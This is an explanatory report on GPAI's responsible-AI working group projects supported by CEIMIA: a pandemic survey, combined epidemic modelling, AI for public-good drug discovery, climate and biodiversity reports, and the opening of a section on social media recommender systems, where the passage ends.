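# The Responsible AI Projects That CEIMIA Supported for the Global Partnership on AI

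## The working group's start in 2020 and its pandemic projects

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) was an intergovernmental body for applied work on the development, use and governance of AI. Canada and France had promoted the idea since 2018, and fourteen countries and the European Union launched GPAI in June 2020. It made no rules, but member governments nominated experts to working groups, which brought their reports and projects to a summit towards the end of each year. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) hosted the secretariat, and GPAI became part of the OECD's own work in 2024.

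The experts had jobs elsewhere, mostly at universities, so GPAI had two support centres, in Paris and Montreal, to run the projects. The Montreal centre, CEIMIA (the International Centre of Expertise in Montreal on Artificial Intelligence), is a non-profit funded by the governments of Canada and Quebec. Its staff managed the experts' projects, helped with research and dealt with the contractors GPAI hired, who did a large share of the work. *Pandemic Resilience* (O'Sullivan, Hupert and colleagues, 2023), which reports on GPAI's epidemic models, has eleven authors, of whom nine were under contract to the support centres and a tenth managed the project for CEIMIA.

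The working group on responsible AI was one of the groups that CEIMIA supported. Its members used "responsible" to mean AI that is human-centred, fair, inclusive and respectful of human rights and democracy, and that serves the public good. Its first co-chairs were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who founded the Montreal research institute Mila, and Raja Chatila, a roboticist at Sorbonne University. According to GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020), the group had 30 members in 17 countries at the end of November 2020, 14 from technical fields and 16 from the social sciences and humanities. Nearly two thirds worked at universities, but some worked at large AI developers, such as Jack Clark at OpenAI (he later co-founded Anthropic), Pushmeet Kohli at DeepMind and Francesca Rossi at IBM. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist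 who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, took part as an observer.

The group had doubled in size by 2022, when GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2022) listed 64 experts from 25 countries. Bengio had stepped down as chair by then but remained a member. Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal and a member since 2020, led the group with Chatila.

The founding members designated some of the first experts and UNESCO recommended the others, but all of them acted independently once appointed. Their reports carry a notice that the contents are the experts' opinions and not necessarily the views of their employers, GPAI's members or the OECD. Governments had therefore not agreed to carry out the reports' recommendations and did not have to reply to them.

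The group first met on 31 July 2020 and needed something to present at a summit in December, so it commissioned its first product. In September it invited bids for a survey of existing work on responsible AI, received nine, and chose The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy. The analysts started on 2 October and delivered on 23 November. Because time was short, The Future Society's *Areas for future action in the responsible AI ecosystem*, which the OECD posted on its site in 2025, is a high-level survey. It covers 30 promising initiatives, which the analysts judged on their effectiveness, capacity to grow, fit with GPAI's aims, and agreement with the OECD's AI principles and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It makes nine recommendations. The working group considered three areas especially pertinent: committees on particular urgent problems, a committee on governance,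 and better practice on diversity and inclusion.

Five committees followed, on drug discovery and open science, climate change, education, social media, and governance. The survey may have had little influence on them, since the co-chairs had already raised the idea of committees on 5 October, when The Future Society first presented its plan of work, and they asked members to sign up for the five topics two weeks before the final text arrived. The members' own interests probably mattered at least as much. By late 2022, drug discovery, climate and social media had each become a project, but none of the four projects that GPAI reported that year was on education or governance.

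### The pandemic subgroup and its first review

The remaining project began in the summer of 2020, when GPAI's task force asked the working group to form a subgroup on AI and the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice Oh, a computer scientist at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, and Paul Suetens, an emeritus professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, chaired the subgroup. Most of its 21 members were technical people who applied AI to medical problems. They also wanted to start with a survey and also hired The Future Society, which had seven weeks to do it.

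*Responsible AI in Pandemic Response*, a survey that The Future Society wrote for GPAI, catalogued 93 initiatives. Sixty-five were AI tools, 19 were platforms for pooling data, people or money, and the rest were ethical frameworks and one governance mechanism. The analysts used desk research to score the 84 tools and platforms on whether they were relevant to pandemics, available and in use. They kept the 30 with the highest scores, added six to cover neglected areas, then studied all 36 through further desk research, surveys and interviews with project leaders.

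The interviews are the most useful part, because the project leaders described what had held them up. Many lacked data. Teams that built software to read chest scans had images mainly from the United States and Europe, so their tools might misdiagnose patients elsewhere. Regulation slowed others. Some developers of CT-scan software had to go back to the US Food and Drug Administration each time they retrained on new data, and in their experience approval could take a month, which is a long time when the disease is new. Rules on how thoroughly to anonymise health data also differed between countries. Some teams could not find users for their tools. One team, at Mexico's National Institute of Astrophysics, Optics and Electronics, could not convince local hospitals that its software for diagnosing COVID-19 from scans would lighten clinicians' work. These accounts all come from developers, who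 have a stake in faster approval.

The survey's main example of public distrust was COVI, a contact-tracing app from Mila, Bengio's institute. An ordinary contact-tracing app alerts users who have been near someone who later tests positive. COVI used machine learning to estimate and update each user's risk of infection from symptoms and past encounters, so that people could take care before anyone had a test result. An accompanying simulator offered health authorities a "heatmap" of symptoms. These features required more sensitive data than most such apps collected, which The Future Society blamed for COVI's poor reception in Canada. In July 2020 the Canadian government launched a different app, COVID Alert, which relied on random codes exchanged between phones.

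The Future Society recommended that GPAI raise public awareness of how contact-tracing apps work and handle data, because its analysts believed disinformation had turned people against some apps that had adequate safeguards. This remedy does not quite fit the diagnosis. If people distrusted COVI because it gathered more about them, the obvious answer is an app that gathers less. In GPAI's *AI & Pandemic Response Sub-Working Group Report* (2020), the subgroup similarly wrote that the current insistence on privacy meant missed opportunities, and it hoped for a balance that gave more weight to the lives data could save.

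One of the four main recommendations was to work on public acceptance. It also covered vaccines and included a suggestion to track anti-vaccine sentiment online with AI tools. The Future Society also wanted GPAI to help shape a global framework for governing health data, support a single web portal for pandemic research, data, models and funding, and set up small task forces to carry out the other recommendations. Members of the subgroup then rated the recommendations and their 17 sub-recommendations from 1 to 5 in an online survey. Twelve of the 21 members answered, or thirteen according to the 27 November count. Based on the answers, the subgroup prioritized the data framework, public awareness of AI applications such as contact-tracing apps, and direct support for initiatives that could bring quick relief. Of these, only direct support became its own project in 2021, alongside the project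 on drug discovery.

### From 66 systems to eleven

The subgroup aimed to choose one to three initiatives to support directly and invited proposals until 18 June 2021, according to the project's web page, GPAI's *Pandemic resilience*. The Future Society again did the preparatory work, this time under a committee that Suetens led with Michael O'Sullivan, an engineering lecturer at the University of Auckland.

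GPAI's *AI and Pandemic Response Working Group* (2021) describes the selection process. The analysts found 66 systems by searching the web and putting out a survey for anyone who had built or adapted an AI system to fight COVID-19. They began sorting these with an OECD scheme that classifies AI systems by their technical characteristics. The committee then worked with them on criteria more closely related to impact: the system's purpose, who made it and where, the AI method, the intended users and countries, and the data behind it, including whom the data described and when they were collected. The classified list went online as a "living repository" that others could use while it was still in progress.

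The committee next judged how readily each system could spread to more people and places, and how much it might help against this pandemic or a later one. That cut the list to 26, from which the committee picked eleven as possible partners for GPAI. Interviews were to follow in 2022 to find the one to three teams that would gain most from a partnership, whether they needed money, expertise, data or legal advice.

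One of the eleven detected COVID-19 in chest CT scans. Another showed how full hospitals were across the United States and recommended patient transfers within a state. A third modelled how the virus would spread depending on how many people wore masks. The 2020 shortlist had already included a study of this kind. In its two simulations, masks had a large effect when at least 80% of the population wore them and very little when half or fewer did. The other eight projects ranged from predicting protein structures to tracking COVID-19 in news stories and social media posts.

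The committee chose projects for their promise. None of the criteria that GPAI lists measures how often a system was right about patients or places that were new to it. The same weakness is easier to see in the 2020 shortlist. Under "credibility", the entry for AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, describes DeepMind as a very reputable organisation. The list also included a drug-discovery competition run by the XPRIZE Foundation that had no tool to offer yet. The Future Society presented CAIAC, a project in which it was a partner, as an example of good collaboration. Suetens did warn readers that the catalogue was neither complete nor the result of a contest.

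Other researchers were meanwhile checking the accuracy of COVID-19 models and finding serious problems. Laure Wynants and colleagues kept a running review in the *BMJ* of models that predict who has the disease or how ill a patient will become. By early 2021 they had covered 232 models, rated almost all of them at high risk of bias, and found two promising enough for further testing. In March 2021, Michael Roberts and colleagues published a review in *Nature Machine Intelligence* of software that reads chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 studies, kept 62 after quality checks, and judged that none of the models had potential clinical use. Some teams had used public image collections that contained duplicates, so the same picture could appear in both training and testing. Others had compared adult COVID-19 patients with small children who had ordinary pneumonia, so the software may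 simply learn to tell adults from children.

The scan-reading tool among GPAI's eleven may have been one of the better ones, but such tools were generally so poor that ranking them by how widely they could be used risked spreading a bad one. The committee seems to have recognized this problem, since it proposed a study for 2022 on how experts could validate promising tools on a larger scale.

### The modelling project and the African pilot

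In February 2022 the subgroup merged into the working group, which took over its projects. The search for partners, now called Pandemic Resilience, had originally aimed to help a few tools reach more people, but it changed direction. Many of the systems in the repository dealt with non-pharmaceutical interventions, such as school closures, lockdowns and masks, and the project team thought that these systems could work together. It invited modelling groups to a workshop, after which five agreed to build something jointly. The 2021 selection thus led to a joint research partnership among modellers. No other partnership with a system from the repository appears to be on record.

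As GPAI described it in 2022, the plan was to collect models from around the world, tune them automatically to the available data, work out the effect of each intervention, include economic factors, and test the result on data from sub-Saharan countries. The aim was to help those countries fight COVID-19 and keep their economies stable. CEIMIA's undated web page *Artificial intelligence for pandemic resilience* goes further and says that the tool "will first be deployed as a pilot in a sub-Saharan African country".

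In 2020, governments received many models that rested on different assumptions and gave conflicting answers. Meteorologists have long known that combining forecasts often helps, but models that share neither inputs nor outputs are hard to combine after they are built. O'Sullivan and colleagues therefore rebuilt three existing models around one standard format. The two from New Zealand divide the population into those who can catch the disease, those who have caught it, those who can pass it on and those who have recovered, and calculate the flow from one group to the next. One adds a controller that represents government policy, and the other treats each move between groups as a matter of chance. The third model, from the American technology company Cognizant, is a neural network. It learned from past cases and policies and has no built-in theory of infection, so its predictions are much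 harder to explain.

All three models draw on a public dataset from the University of Oxford that records government measures, cases and deaths. The New Zealand models also need quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as how many people one carrier of a given variant infects. Some of these should be the same everywhere, some are specific to one country, and some apply to only one model. The team used a genetic algorithm to find good values. It begins with a few dozen sets of guesses, runs the models with each, and keeps the sets whose results come closest to the recorded cases and deaths. It then recombines and slightly alters those sets and repeats the process for hundreds of rounds. With three countries, 20 sets of guesses and 100 rounds, each of the two models runs 6,000 times.

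Early results were mixed. The models at first predicted far too many cases for New Zealand, Kenya, Italy and the United Kingdom in the spring of 2020, but became more accurate as the search continued. After 500 rounds, the best versions followed the British wave of deaths reasonably well and were off by fewer than eight deaths a day in Kenya, but they still did not work for Sweden.

The main finding is that the combined model cut average prediction errors by at least half compared with its component models. This was not a test of the whole set.

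The result for combined models comes from a single scenario, cases in Argentina in March and April 2021, and the only models combined were Cognizant's own. For each day, the program picked one of the neural networks at random and used its forecast. This helps because such a network feeds each day's forecast into the next, so one overestimate leads to a bigger one, and switching between networks interrupts the build-up. O'Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge the limit and name including the New Zealand models as the next step. As of 2023, they had shown a fix for a known fault in one kind of model but had not yet tested whether models from different countries and traditions do better together, which was the point of the project.

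Their advice to governments depends less on that result. They want officials and modellers to meet and rehearse with the models before the next pandemic. They also want a standard format for public health data, because the Oxford dataset had depended on volunteers who gathered much of it by hand, and its team had since broken up. Each country would first standardise its own data, and foreign models could then run on them without the data leaving the country. After that, countries could choose to share their data with others.

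A later report from the same GPAI project describes some further progress, according to its abstract on the website of Cognizant, which has an interest in the outcome. Long runs of the genetic algorithm improved the models' accuracy by about 60%, and the combined model did moderately better than before in places with many cases. The team still had to add models that work well where case numbers are low, which would matter in much of sub-Saharan Africa, where countries recorded few cases relative to their population.

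There seems to be no public record that the pilot there took place. Kenya's past data served as a test case, and Patrick McSharry of Carnegie Mellon University Africa, in Rwanda, co-wrote the 2023 paper, but O'Sullivan and colleagues name no government that used the models. They wrote that using the technology would take close collaboration between researchers, software engineers and decision makers, and that such an ecosystem "does not yet exist".

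## Recommendations on AI for drug discovery, 2021–2023

The pandemic subgroup's other project in 2021 was about using AI to find new medicines, especially antibiotics. Bengio and Oh led it. Allison Cohen, who managed applied projects at Mila, and Elliot Layne, a doctoral student in computer science at McGill University, did the writing. More than 25 specialists advised them, meeting about once a month from May to September. The advisers included Regina Barzilay of MIT, whose team had used AI to find an antibiotic in 2020, and Aled Edwards, head of the Structural Genomics Consortium, a research partnership that makes its results free for anyone to use.

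The project produced advice for governments and did no drug research. Cohen and Layne (2021) presented this advice in *Artificial Intelligence for Public Good Drug Discovery* at GPAI's summit in Paris that November.

### Why new antibiotics need public money

Bacteria evolve resistance to widely used drugs, so doctors reserve new antibiotics for patients whom the older ones no longer help. This is good medicine, but it keeps sales low. Cohen and Layne estimate that getting a drug through trials and regulatory review costs one to three billion dollars and can take ten years or more. The drugs that succeed must also pay for the many that fail. Most pharmaceutical companies have therefore given up research on antibiotics. They also neglect diseases that mainly affect poor countries. Between 2000 and 2011, 11% of the world's burden of disease came from illnesses that received little or no attention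 from the industry.

Economists call this a market failure, because a new antibiotic is worth far more to society than its maker can earn from it. For example, the American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic, plazomicin, in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following April.

AI could lower the cost of finding drugs by picking out the candidates most likely to succeed. It needs many examples to do this, including failures, because a model trained only on good drugs cannot learn what makes a molecule useless. Companies rarely publish their failures. A patent protects a finished drug but not the thousands of measurements behind it, so a company can protect those only by keeping them secret. Cohen and Layne conclude that governments should pay for the neglected research and require openness in return. Some projects would fail, but governments can spread the risk over many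 projects and countries.

Sharing data may make antibiotics cheaper to discover, but it does not increase their sales. Cohen and Layne acknowledge this, so their recommendations also cover clinical trials and government purchasing.

### How a model searches for a drug

The simplest use of AI in drug discovery is to predict a molecule's properties. Researchers train a model on molecules that have already been measured in the laboratory, for example for how toxic they are or how strongly they bind to a bacterial protein. The model learns which arrangements of atoms tend to go with which results, and can then estimate the results for untested molecules. Its estimates are most reliable for molecules similar to those it learned from, so a model trained on only one class of drug may do badly on another.

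The main example in the report is halicin, which Barzilay's team at MIT described in *Cell* in 2020. The researchers tested 2,335 molecules to see which stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, and trained a model on the results. They ran the model on a library of about 6,000 known compounds and tested the 99 it ranked highest, of which 51 worked. Halicin, once studied as a diabetes treatment, stood out because its structure was unlike that of existing antibiotics. It also cured infections in mice. The team later retrained the model with the new results and searched more than 100 million molecules in days.

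Retraining turns a single search into a loop, which computer scientists call active learning. The model proposes a batch of molecules, a laboratory tests them, researchers add the results to the training data, and the retrained model proposes the next batch. If the twenty molecules with the highest predicted scores are nearly identical, testing all of them reveals little more than testing two or three. It can be better to include some whose predicted scores are uncertain, since those results will improve the model's later predictions most. Cohen and Layne expected laboratory speed to become the limit, so they also wanted governments to fund robotics and methods that screen hundreds of thousands of candidates at once.

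Halicin is good evidence that AI can find antibiotics, but weaker evidence that company secrecy prevents it from doing so. The MIT team produced its own training data, and a couple of thousand molecules were enough. Cohen and Layne note that halicin needed only chemical data, and that open data on clinical trials, drug combinations or patients' genes is much harder to find. Halicin also does not appear to have reached human trials, which are the expensive part of drug development.

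In an interview for Science|Business' *AI-assisted drug discovery held back by private sector secrecy on datasets* (2021), Bengio gave the better example of AlphaFold. DeepMind could train it to predict the shapes of proteins because scientists had shared protein structures for decades. They did so partly because journals began to require it, which supports the report's view that openness needs rules as well as goodwill.

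### The seven recommendations

Cohen and Layne make seven recommendations:

1. Governments should fund academic research on AI for drug discovery, especially where companies see no profit. The results should be open, and some grants should pay specifically for building good open datasets.
2. They should pay for training and software so that people throughout the field can use AI.
3. They should set up procurement programmes to turn academic prototypes into industrial methods and finished drugs. These would cover part of the research costs in advance and reward good results, with several teams competing. The contracts would require data sharing and prevent abusive prices.
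4. They should offer financial incentives for clinical trials of promising drugs that companies would not otherwise test.
5. They should coordinate all this internationally, so that companies face similar rules everywhere and poorer countries gain know-how and cheap medicines.
6. Experts should study in more depth which incentives would lead companies to share data, particularly from trials.
7. Governments should create a permanent international non-profit organisation, or use an existing one, to coordinate the work and manage jointly funded projects.

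The further study was important because the report only sketches how to pay companies for their data. GPAI left the study out when it summarised the other six recommendations a year later, and no such study seems to have followed.

Cohen and Layne discuss two candidates for the non-profit. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi) had developed nine treatments, including fexinidazole for sleeping sickness. In 2016, DNDi and the World Health Organization set up the Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership (GARDP), which became independent three years later. Both candidates had international membership, scientific expertise, a mandate to work where the market fails, a commitment to low prices, and the ability to bring drugs to patients or find partners who could. Cohen and Layne credit only GARDP with promoting open data, which seems unfair to DNDi because it already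 ran the Open Synthesis Network, where students make molecules for neglected diseases and share the results.

GARDP was the closer match because it worked on drug-resistant infections and planned to explore AI. DNDi had achieved much more. GARDP reports that the first approval of a treatment from its portfolio came only in 2025.

### Paying companies to share

In the short term, Cohen and Layne want governments to write data sharing into their grants and contracts. In the longer term, they suggest three ways to compensate companies.

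The first is a royalty, which would require a new legal right. A company that registered its data could not stop others from using them. But if someone made a profitable product using the data, the company could claim a share of the profit on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, a standard borrowed from patent licensing. It could sue if it received nothing.

The second is recognition. Academics share data partly because others then cite them, and companies could receive formal credit in the same way. Cohen and Layne expect that credit alone would often be too little, so governments might have to pay more for the original contract to cover the earnings a company gives up. They consider this worthwhile if the data's public value exceeds the extra cost, but they do not estimate either.

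The third is a later payment by government. A company whose data had helped produce an important drug could present its case and receive a sum based on the drug's benefit to public health. Smaller prizes could reward earlier progress, such as discovering an antibiotic that has yet to go through trials.

A royalty would be enough if the company expected it to exceed the cost of sharing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has a large set of failed experiments. Preparing the data for release would cost $1 million, and the company expects to lose another $2 million because competitors would learn from the data. It estimates a 10% chance that another company will use the data to develop a drug that earns $2 billion in profit. A 2% royalty on that profit would be $40 million, so the expected royalty is $4 million, which is more than the $3 million cost of sharing.

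Now suppose the drug is an antibiotic that earns only $100 million. The royalty falls to $2 million and its expected value to $200,000, far below the cost of sharing. The company would break even only with a royalty of 30%. Even with the profitable drug, sharing would lose money if the $4 million arrived after ten years and the company discounted future income by 8% a year, because that sum would be worth only about $1.9 million today.

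A royalty is a share of profits, so it is least useful for the drugs that most concern Cohen and Layne, which earn little. Later government payments suit antibiotics better because the payments depend on the benefit to health. In the example, a promise of $30 million if the antibiotic succeeds would cover the company's costs, before allowing for delay. Both schemes also require working out how much one dataset contributed, which will be difficult when a model was trained on dozens.

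### How well the argument holds up

The report cites a forecast that drug-resistant infections could kill 10 million people a year by 2050, from a review that the economist Jim O'Neill led for the British government. Newer estimates are lower but differ widely. The campaign publication *Antimicrobial Resistance* (2025) gives 1.9 million deaths a year by 2050, and Indian Pharma Post's *GSK and Fleming Initiative launch bold new fight against antimicrobial resistance* (2025) gives 8.22 million, up from 4.71 million in 2021.

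Both forecasts match those of a 2024 study in *The Lancet*, which counted deaths in two ways. The lower figure covers people who would have survived if their infection had not been resistant. The higher figure covers everyone whose death a resistant infection contributed to, including those who might have died of the same infection even if drugs had worked. O'Neill's forecast was meant to count deaths the first way, so the comparable estimate is now 1.9 million a year, about a fifth of his. The case for public money still holds, because that is still a great many deaths and the sales problem is the same.

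Cohen and Layne also write that work on drugs against resistant microbes has almost completely halted, which is a slight overstatement. In 2020, 23 companies set up the AMR Action Fund with $1 billion for clinical development of antibiotics. In November 2025 the drug company GSK committed £45 million to six research programmes on resistance that use AI, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *AI project to tackle drug resistance launched as cases rise across Europe* (2025). These sums are modest, since by the report's own estimate the fund's $1 billion might pay for one drug. A review of the industry covered by Euronews (2026) found seven innovative late-stage projects, four of them at smaller companies, but still described the development of such drugs as sparse.

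The more serious weakness is that most of the money in drug development goes on trials, while the open datasets that Cohen and Layne can point to mostly help in the early stages. Cohen and Layne end with two imaginary success stories. In the first, a start-up in Guinea uses openly shared data and AI to find a treatment for a neglected tropical disease, but it depends on a government grant to pay for the clinical trials, which the story mentions only briefly. AI might also make trials cheaper, for instance by choosing suitable patients, but this needs the medical data that are hardest to share.

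Medical records are hard to share mainly because of privacy. Cohen and Layne reply that much of the chemical data involves no patients, and that researchers can use medical records under stricter conditions. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic information on half a million people, gives access only to approved researchers. Hospitals can also use federated learning, in which each trains a model on its own records and shares what the model has learned, so the records never leave the hospital. Cohen and Layne point out that this works only among a fixed group of institutions that have agreed to cooperate. Computing on encrypted data is more secure but can be expensive. With these safeguards, medical data would be available to some researchers but not open to everyone.

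Another objection is that openness could help someone who wants to cause harm. The report's call for open science excludes research on how viruses could become more dangerous, and the report recommends careful thought before publishing biological knowledge that could threaten public safety. This limit is sensible, but Cohen and Layne do not say who would apply it. Toxicity data are a harder case because drug developers need them to rule out dangerous molecules, but others could misuse them.

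### The 2022 update and the "moonshot"

The team spent 2022 presenting its recommendations to governments, companies, international health organisations and investors. *AI for Public Good Drug Discovery* (Cohen and Layne, 2022) summarises the responses by sector, without naming the organisations or giving their number.

Drug resistance was among the top three priorities of the G7 countries, whose finance ministers had promised to support research. Officials wanted both "push" incentives, which pay for research in advance, and "pull" incentives, which reward success. Britain had just begun to use pull incentives. From July 2022, its health service paid a fixed annual fee for two antibiotics, regardless of how much doctors used them. It is less clear how much officials knew about AI. Cohen and Layne write that Canadian policy makers were aware of its potential in prediction, disease surveillance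 and drug development. The working group's annual report, published a month later, describes governments' knowledge of the same three areas as introductory.

The most useful criticism came from companies, which said that existing open datasets were often out of date, of poor quality or unsuitable for the task, so a new drug company had to create its own. If this is right, opening up existing data would not be enough. Someone would have to pay for new data designed for training AI, as the first recommendation proposes.

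Companies also said that starting a drug business takes so much money that government investment is vital, and that venture capital funds usually want returns sooner than drug development can provide. The investors thought that demand from buyers would produce more innovation than support for suppliers, which is an argument for pull incentives. The health organisations said that donors are hard to coordinate and that poorer countries often contribute data without sharing the benefits.

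In response, Cohen and Layne proposed a "moonshot" that would bring AI specialists into existing health programmes. Organisations such as DNDi and GARDP already worked on neglected drugs but often lacked people with industry-level AI skills. The project would identify where AI could help them, find universities or companies to provide that help, and arrange funding. Participants would share their data and methods, including those from failed projects. This plan was more modest, and probably more realistic, than founding a new drug developer.

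The team planned to start in Canada, where it would look for support and identify obstacles. It hoped that Canadian backing would persuade other G7 countries. It would talk to possible partners abroad at the same time and eventually run a pilot with an international health institution. It was also studying whether Canada could have something like BARDA, the American agency that funds vaccines and drugs for health emergencies, and whether this could be a model for a global fund.

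Cohen presented the plan at GPAI's Tokyo summit in November 2022 (Mila, 2022). There is no sign that the partnership was ever founded or the pilot funded. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* from that year still lists securing money as a next step, whereas its entry for the climate project names a government that had already contributed. The working group's plans for 2023 continued the climate and social media projects but left out drug discovery, which is also missing from the 2024 projects on the OECD's *Working Group on Responsible AI* page.

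CEIMIA's *Rapport d'activité* (2025), which runs to March 2024, lists more than C$7.7 million in outside contributions since the centre began. None of the items mentions drug discovery, though some smaller ones, such as donations, do not specify a project. CEIMIA's undated web page *Artificial intelligence for drug discovery* still describes the partnership in the future tense and invites interested organisations to help.

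### Open data without GPAI

Others have since done some of what the report recommended. The largest project is LIGAND-AI, which started in January 2026 with a five-year budget of more than €60 million. Pfizer and the Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) lead the project, which has 18 partners in nine countries, according to SGC's *IHI Project LIGAND-AI Launches to Advance Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Driven Drug Discovery* (2026). The Innovative Health Initiative, a joint programme of the European Union and industry, funds it. The partners will measure which small molecules bind to thousands of human proteins, publish billions of results, and use them to train models that predict new matches. EMBL's *Powering drug discovery through AI-ready protein–ligand data* explains that the raw data and the confirmed matches will go into two public databases.

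Edwards, who advised on the 2021 report, coordinates LIGAND-AI, but this personal link does not show that the report influenced the project. Neither announcement mentions GPAI, and Edwards's consortium had practised open science for well over a decade before GPAI existed. The project also has different targets, since it studies human proteins involved in cancer, neurological disorders and rare diseases, while antibiotics usually have to act on bacterial proteins.

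LIGAND-AI, whose partners include Pfizer, AstraZeneca and Novo Nordisk, suggests that large companies will join an open project under the right conditions. The project will produce new data to share, so nobody has to work out what a company should receive for giving up its existing secrets. This approach is closer to the report's advice to fund open datasets than to its royalty scheme.

OpenBind, a British project, is also producing new data on how molecules bind to proteins. Rosetta Commons' *OpenBind releases initial structure and affinity dataset for structure-based machine learning* (2026) describes the project's first release, which covers a target for pandemic preparedness, an enzyme that enterovirus A71 needs to multiply. The data were not in the public collections that developers use to train their models, so researchers can use them to test how well a model handles unfamiliar data.

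For antibiotics, the nearest equivalent is Gr-ADI, a consortium that looks for drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, whose extra outer membrane keeps many antibiotics out. Novo Nordisk Foundation's *New global consortium aims to transform antibiotic discovery* announced US$60 million over three years for the consortium's research teams, which will share their data openly and work together. The money comes from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the Gates Foundation and Wellcome, whereas Cohen and Layne had wanted governments to pay.

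## Climate, biodiversity and social media projects, 2021–2024

Alongside drug discovery, the working group chose two projects for 2021, one on the environment and one on social media. Chatila led the environment project, RAISE (Responsible AI Strategy for the Environment), with Nicolas Miailhe, the founder of The Future Society. Lee Tiedrich of Duke University had joined as a third leader by 2022. RAISE also began with advice to governments.

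### The climate report

People from two outside groups wrote that advice: Peter Clutton-Brock of the Centre for AI & Climate in Britain, and David Rolnick, Priya Donti and Lynn Kaack of Climate Change AI, a network of researchers. According to Climate Change AI's *Climate Change and AI* (2021), the report contains 48 recommendations and was due to be presented at the COP26 climate conference on 8 November 2021.

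In *Climate Change and AI*, Clutton-Brock, Rolnick and colleagues (2021) argue that useful tools already exist but stall before they are widely used. DeepMind's software cut the energy needed to cool Google's data centres by 30–40%. Factories could use something similar, but few teams understand both AI and industrial equipment. A system from the engineering firm Arup makes buildings in Hong Kong and elsewhere 10–30% more energy-efficient, but it spreads only as fast as owners refit their buildings. These are showcase projects, so their results don't show what a typical project would save.

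Some of the obstacles come from rules. Electricity markets, for example, often require generators to forecast their output several hours ahead, which suits a gas plant better than a wind farm. Faster software can't help much until the market allows trading closer to real time. In other areas, such as monitoring forests or emissions, there is little money to be made, so Clutton-Brock and colleagues want governments to pay for these services permanently.

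Most of the other recommendations concern data, money and skills. Governments should set up task forces to open up data in the industries that matter most for the climate, put AI experts in their climate policy teams, and train officials. They should choose projects by their likely effect on emissions rather than how advanced the technology is. Money for research on making AI more efficient should come mainly from AI budgets, so that it doesn't use up climate funding. The advice is sensible, but 48 recommendations are a lot, and Chatila and Miailhe admit in their foreword that the report is not a delivery plan.

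### AI's own emissions

Clutton-Brock and colleagues describe three ways in which AI can raise emissions. First, the computers it runs on use energy, and making them also causes emissions. Second, AI can help with polluting work, such as finding oil and gas. According to one market forecast, it would add $425 billion to the oil and gas industry's profits by 2025. Third, AI can change how people behave. Self-driving cars might use less fuel per kilometre, but people may travel much further by car if driving becomes effortless.

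According to the paper, the second and third effects are plausibly much larger than the first. Computing gets more attention because it is easier to measure and, the paper suggests, because some companies may rather talk about efficient data centres than about what their algorithms do for oil firms. The paper therefore recommends that governments stop funding AI for fossil fuel extraction and buy AI services only from companies whose net-zero targets include suppliers and customers. It also recommends including cloud computing in emissions reporting and carbon pricing, because a company that rents computers can otherwise leave those computers' emissions out of its main figures.

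The report could not quantify this comparison because data-centre operators did not publish how much of their load was AI, and research on the effects of applications consisted mostly of case studies. It came out a year before ChatGPT, and AI computing has grown enormously since. The ranking may still be right, but it was an informed guess in 2021 and needs checking against newer data.

The working group then helped the OECD work out what to measure. Their joint November 2022 report on AI's environmental footprint separates the direct effects of computing from the indirect effects of applications. GPAI's summary lists five gaps, including the lack of agreed standards, the difficulty of separating AI from other computing, and the neglect of effects other than energy use and carbon, such as water consumption.

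RAISE also wrote a self-assessment guide for electricity companies to check whether they have found uses for AI and have the staff, data, computers and internal rules to manage it. Similar guides for transport, agriculture and heavy industry were to follow within months. The OECD's list of the group's reports includes the electricity guide, dated December 2022, and one later readiness report, dated November 2024.

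### Biodiversity and the 2023 workshop

The second large RAISE report, *Biodiversity and Artificial Intelligence*, had sixteen authors under contract to CEIMIA, mainly from the conservation organisation WWF, Oxford University and the consultancy KPMG. Clutton-Brock, Ament and colleagues (2022) found that most existing tools are used to monitor nature more efficiently. One widely used program, MegaDetector, picks out the pictures from automatic wildlife cameras that show animals, so that other software can identify the species.

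Such tools save a great deal of work, but counting a declining species more accurately does not stop its decline. The paper argues that short-term profit has usually beaten conservation, and that adding AI to methods that have already failed is unlikely to help. It recommends using AI instead to find out who is causing the damage, and calls for governments to adopt tools like Global Fishing Watch, which tracks fishing vessels. It also recommends that governments make companies in the most harmful industries disclose supply-chain data, and set up "Biodiversity Policy AI Labs" where officials and AI experts can work together. It proposes a new international body to collect data on the causes of biodiversity loss, since the main global database pools only records of where species occur.

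Much of this data would come from poorer countries, where most of the threatened species live and where communities may not want outsiders to collect it. The biodiversity report recommends following the CARE principles, which give Indigenous peoples authority over data about them and their land, and using methods that leave sensitive data where it is. It also warns that surveillance tools could be used against environmental activists. It covers AI's own footprint in less depth than the climate report does. It names the carbon from energy use and the mining of materials for hardware as a direct risk to nature, and suggests reusing waste heat from data centres, but does not estimate either effect.

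Six of the report's sixteen authors worked for KPMG, which advises companies on sustainability. This may partly explain its optimism about business. The report predicts a "Cambrian explosion" of start-ups and encourages conservation projects to sell services to companies, although it also warns that companies may use AI for greenwashing.

In August 2023, RAISE held a four-hour online workshop with people from 37 organisations, including the UN's climate panel and IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity. According to GPAI's *Responsible AI Strategy for the Environment* (2023), the workshop led to plans for RAISE to draw up a joint programme with IPBES and, in 2024, to start a project on standards for measuring environmental impact beyond energy and carbon.

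Neither plan seems to have produced a published result. The OECD's list for 2024 has no report with IPBES and none on measurement standards. In June 2024, according to CEIMIA, RAISE did hold a webinar with a climate centre of the engineers' association IEEE on sustainability over the life of an AI system. *Standardization AI Sustainability*, a Sustainable AI Coalition document on standards for AI's environmental impact, also lists Miailhe for GPAI, but it doesn't link that work to the workshop.

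### Measuring what a feed does to its users

The social media project had a narrower aim and a more original proposal. Alistair Knott, a computer scientist in New Zealand, led it with Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa and, at first, Kate Hannah of the University of Auckland. They studied recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or articles each user sees. These systems learn from what a user has clicked on, watched or shared, predict what will hold their attention, and put it near the top of the feed.

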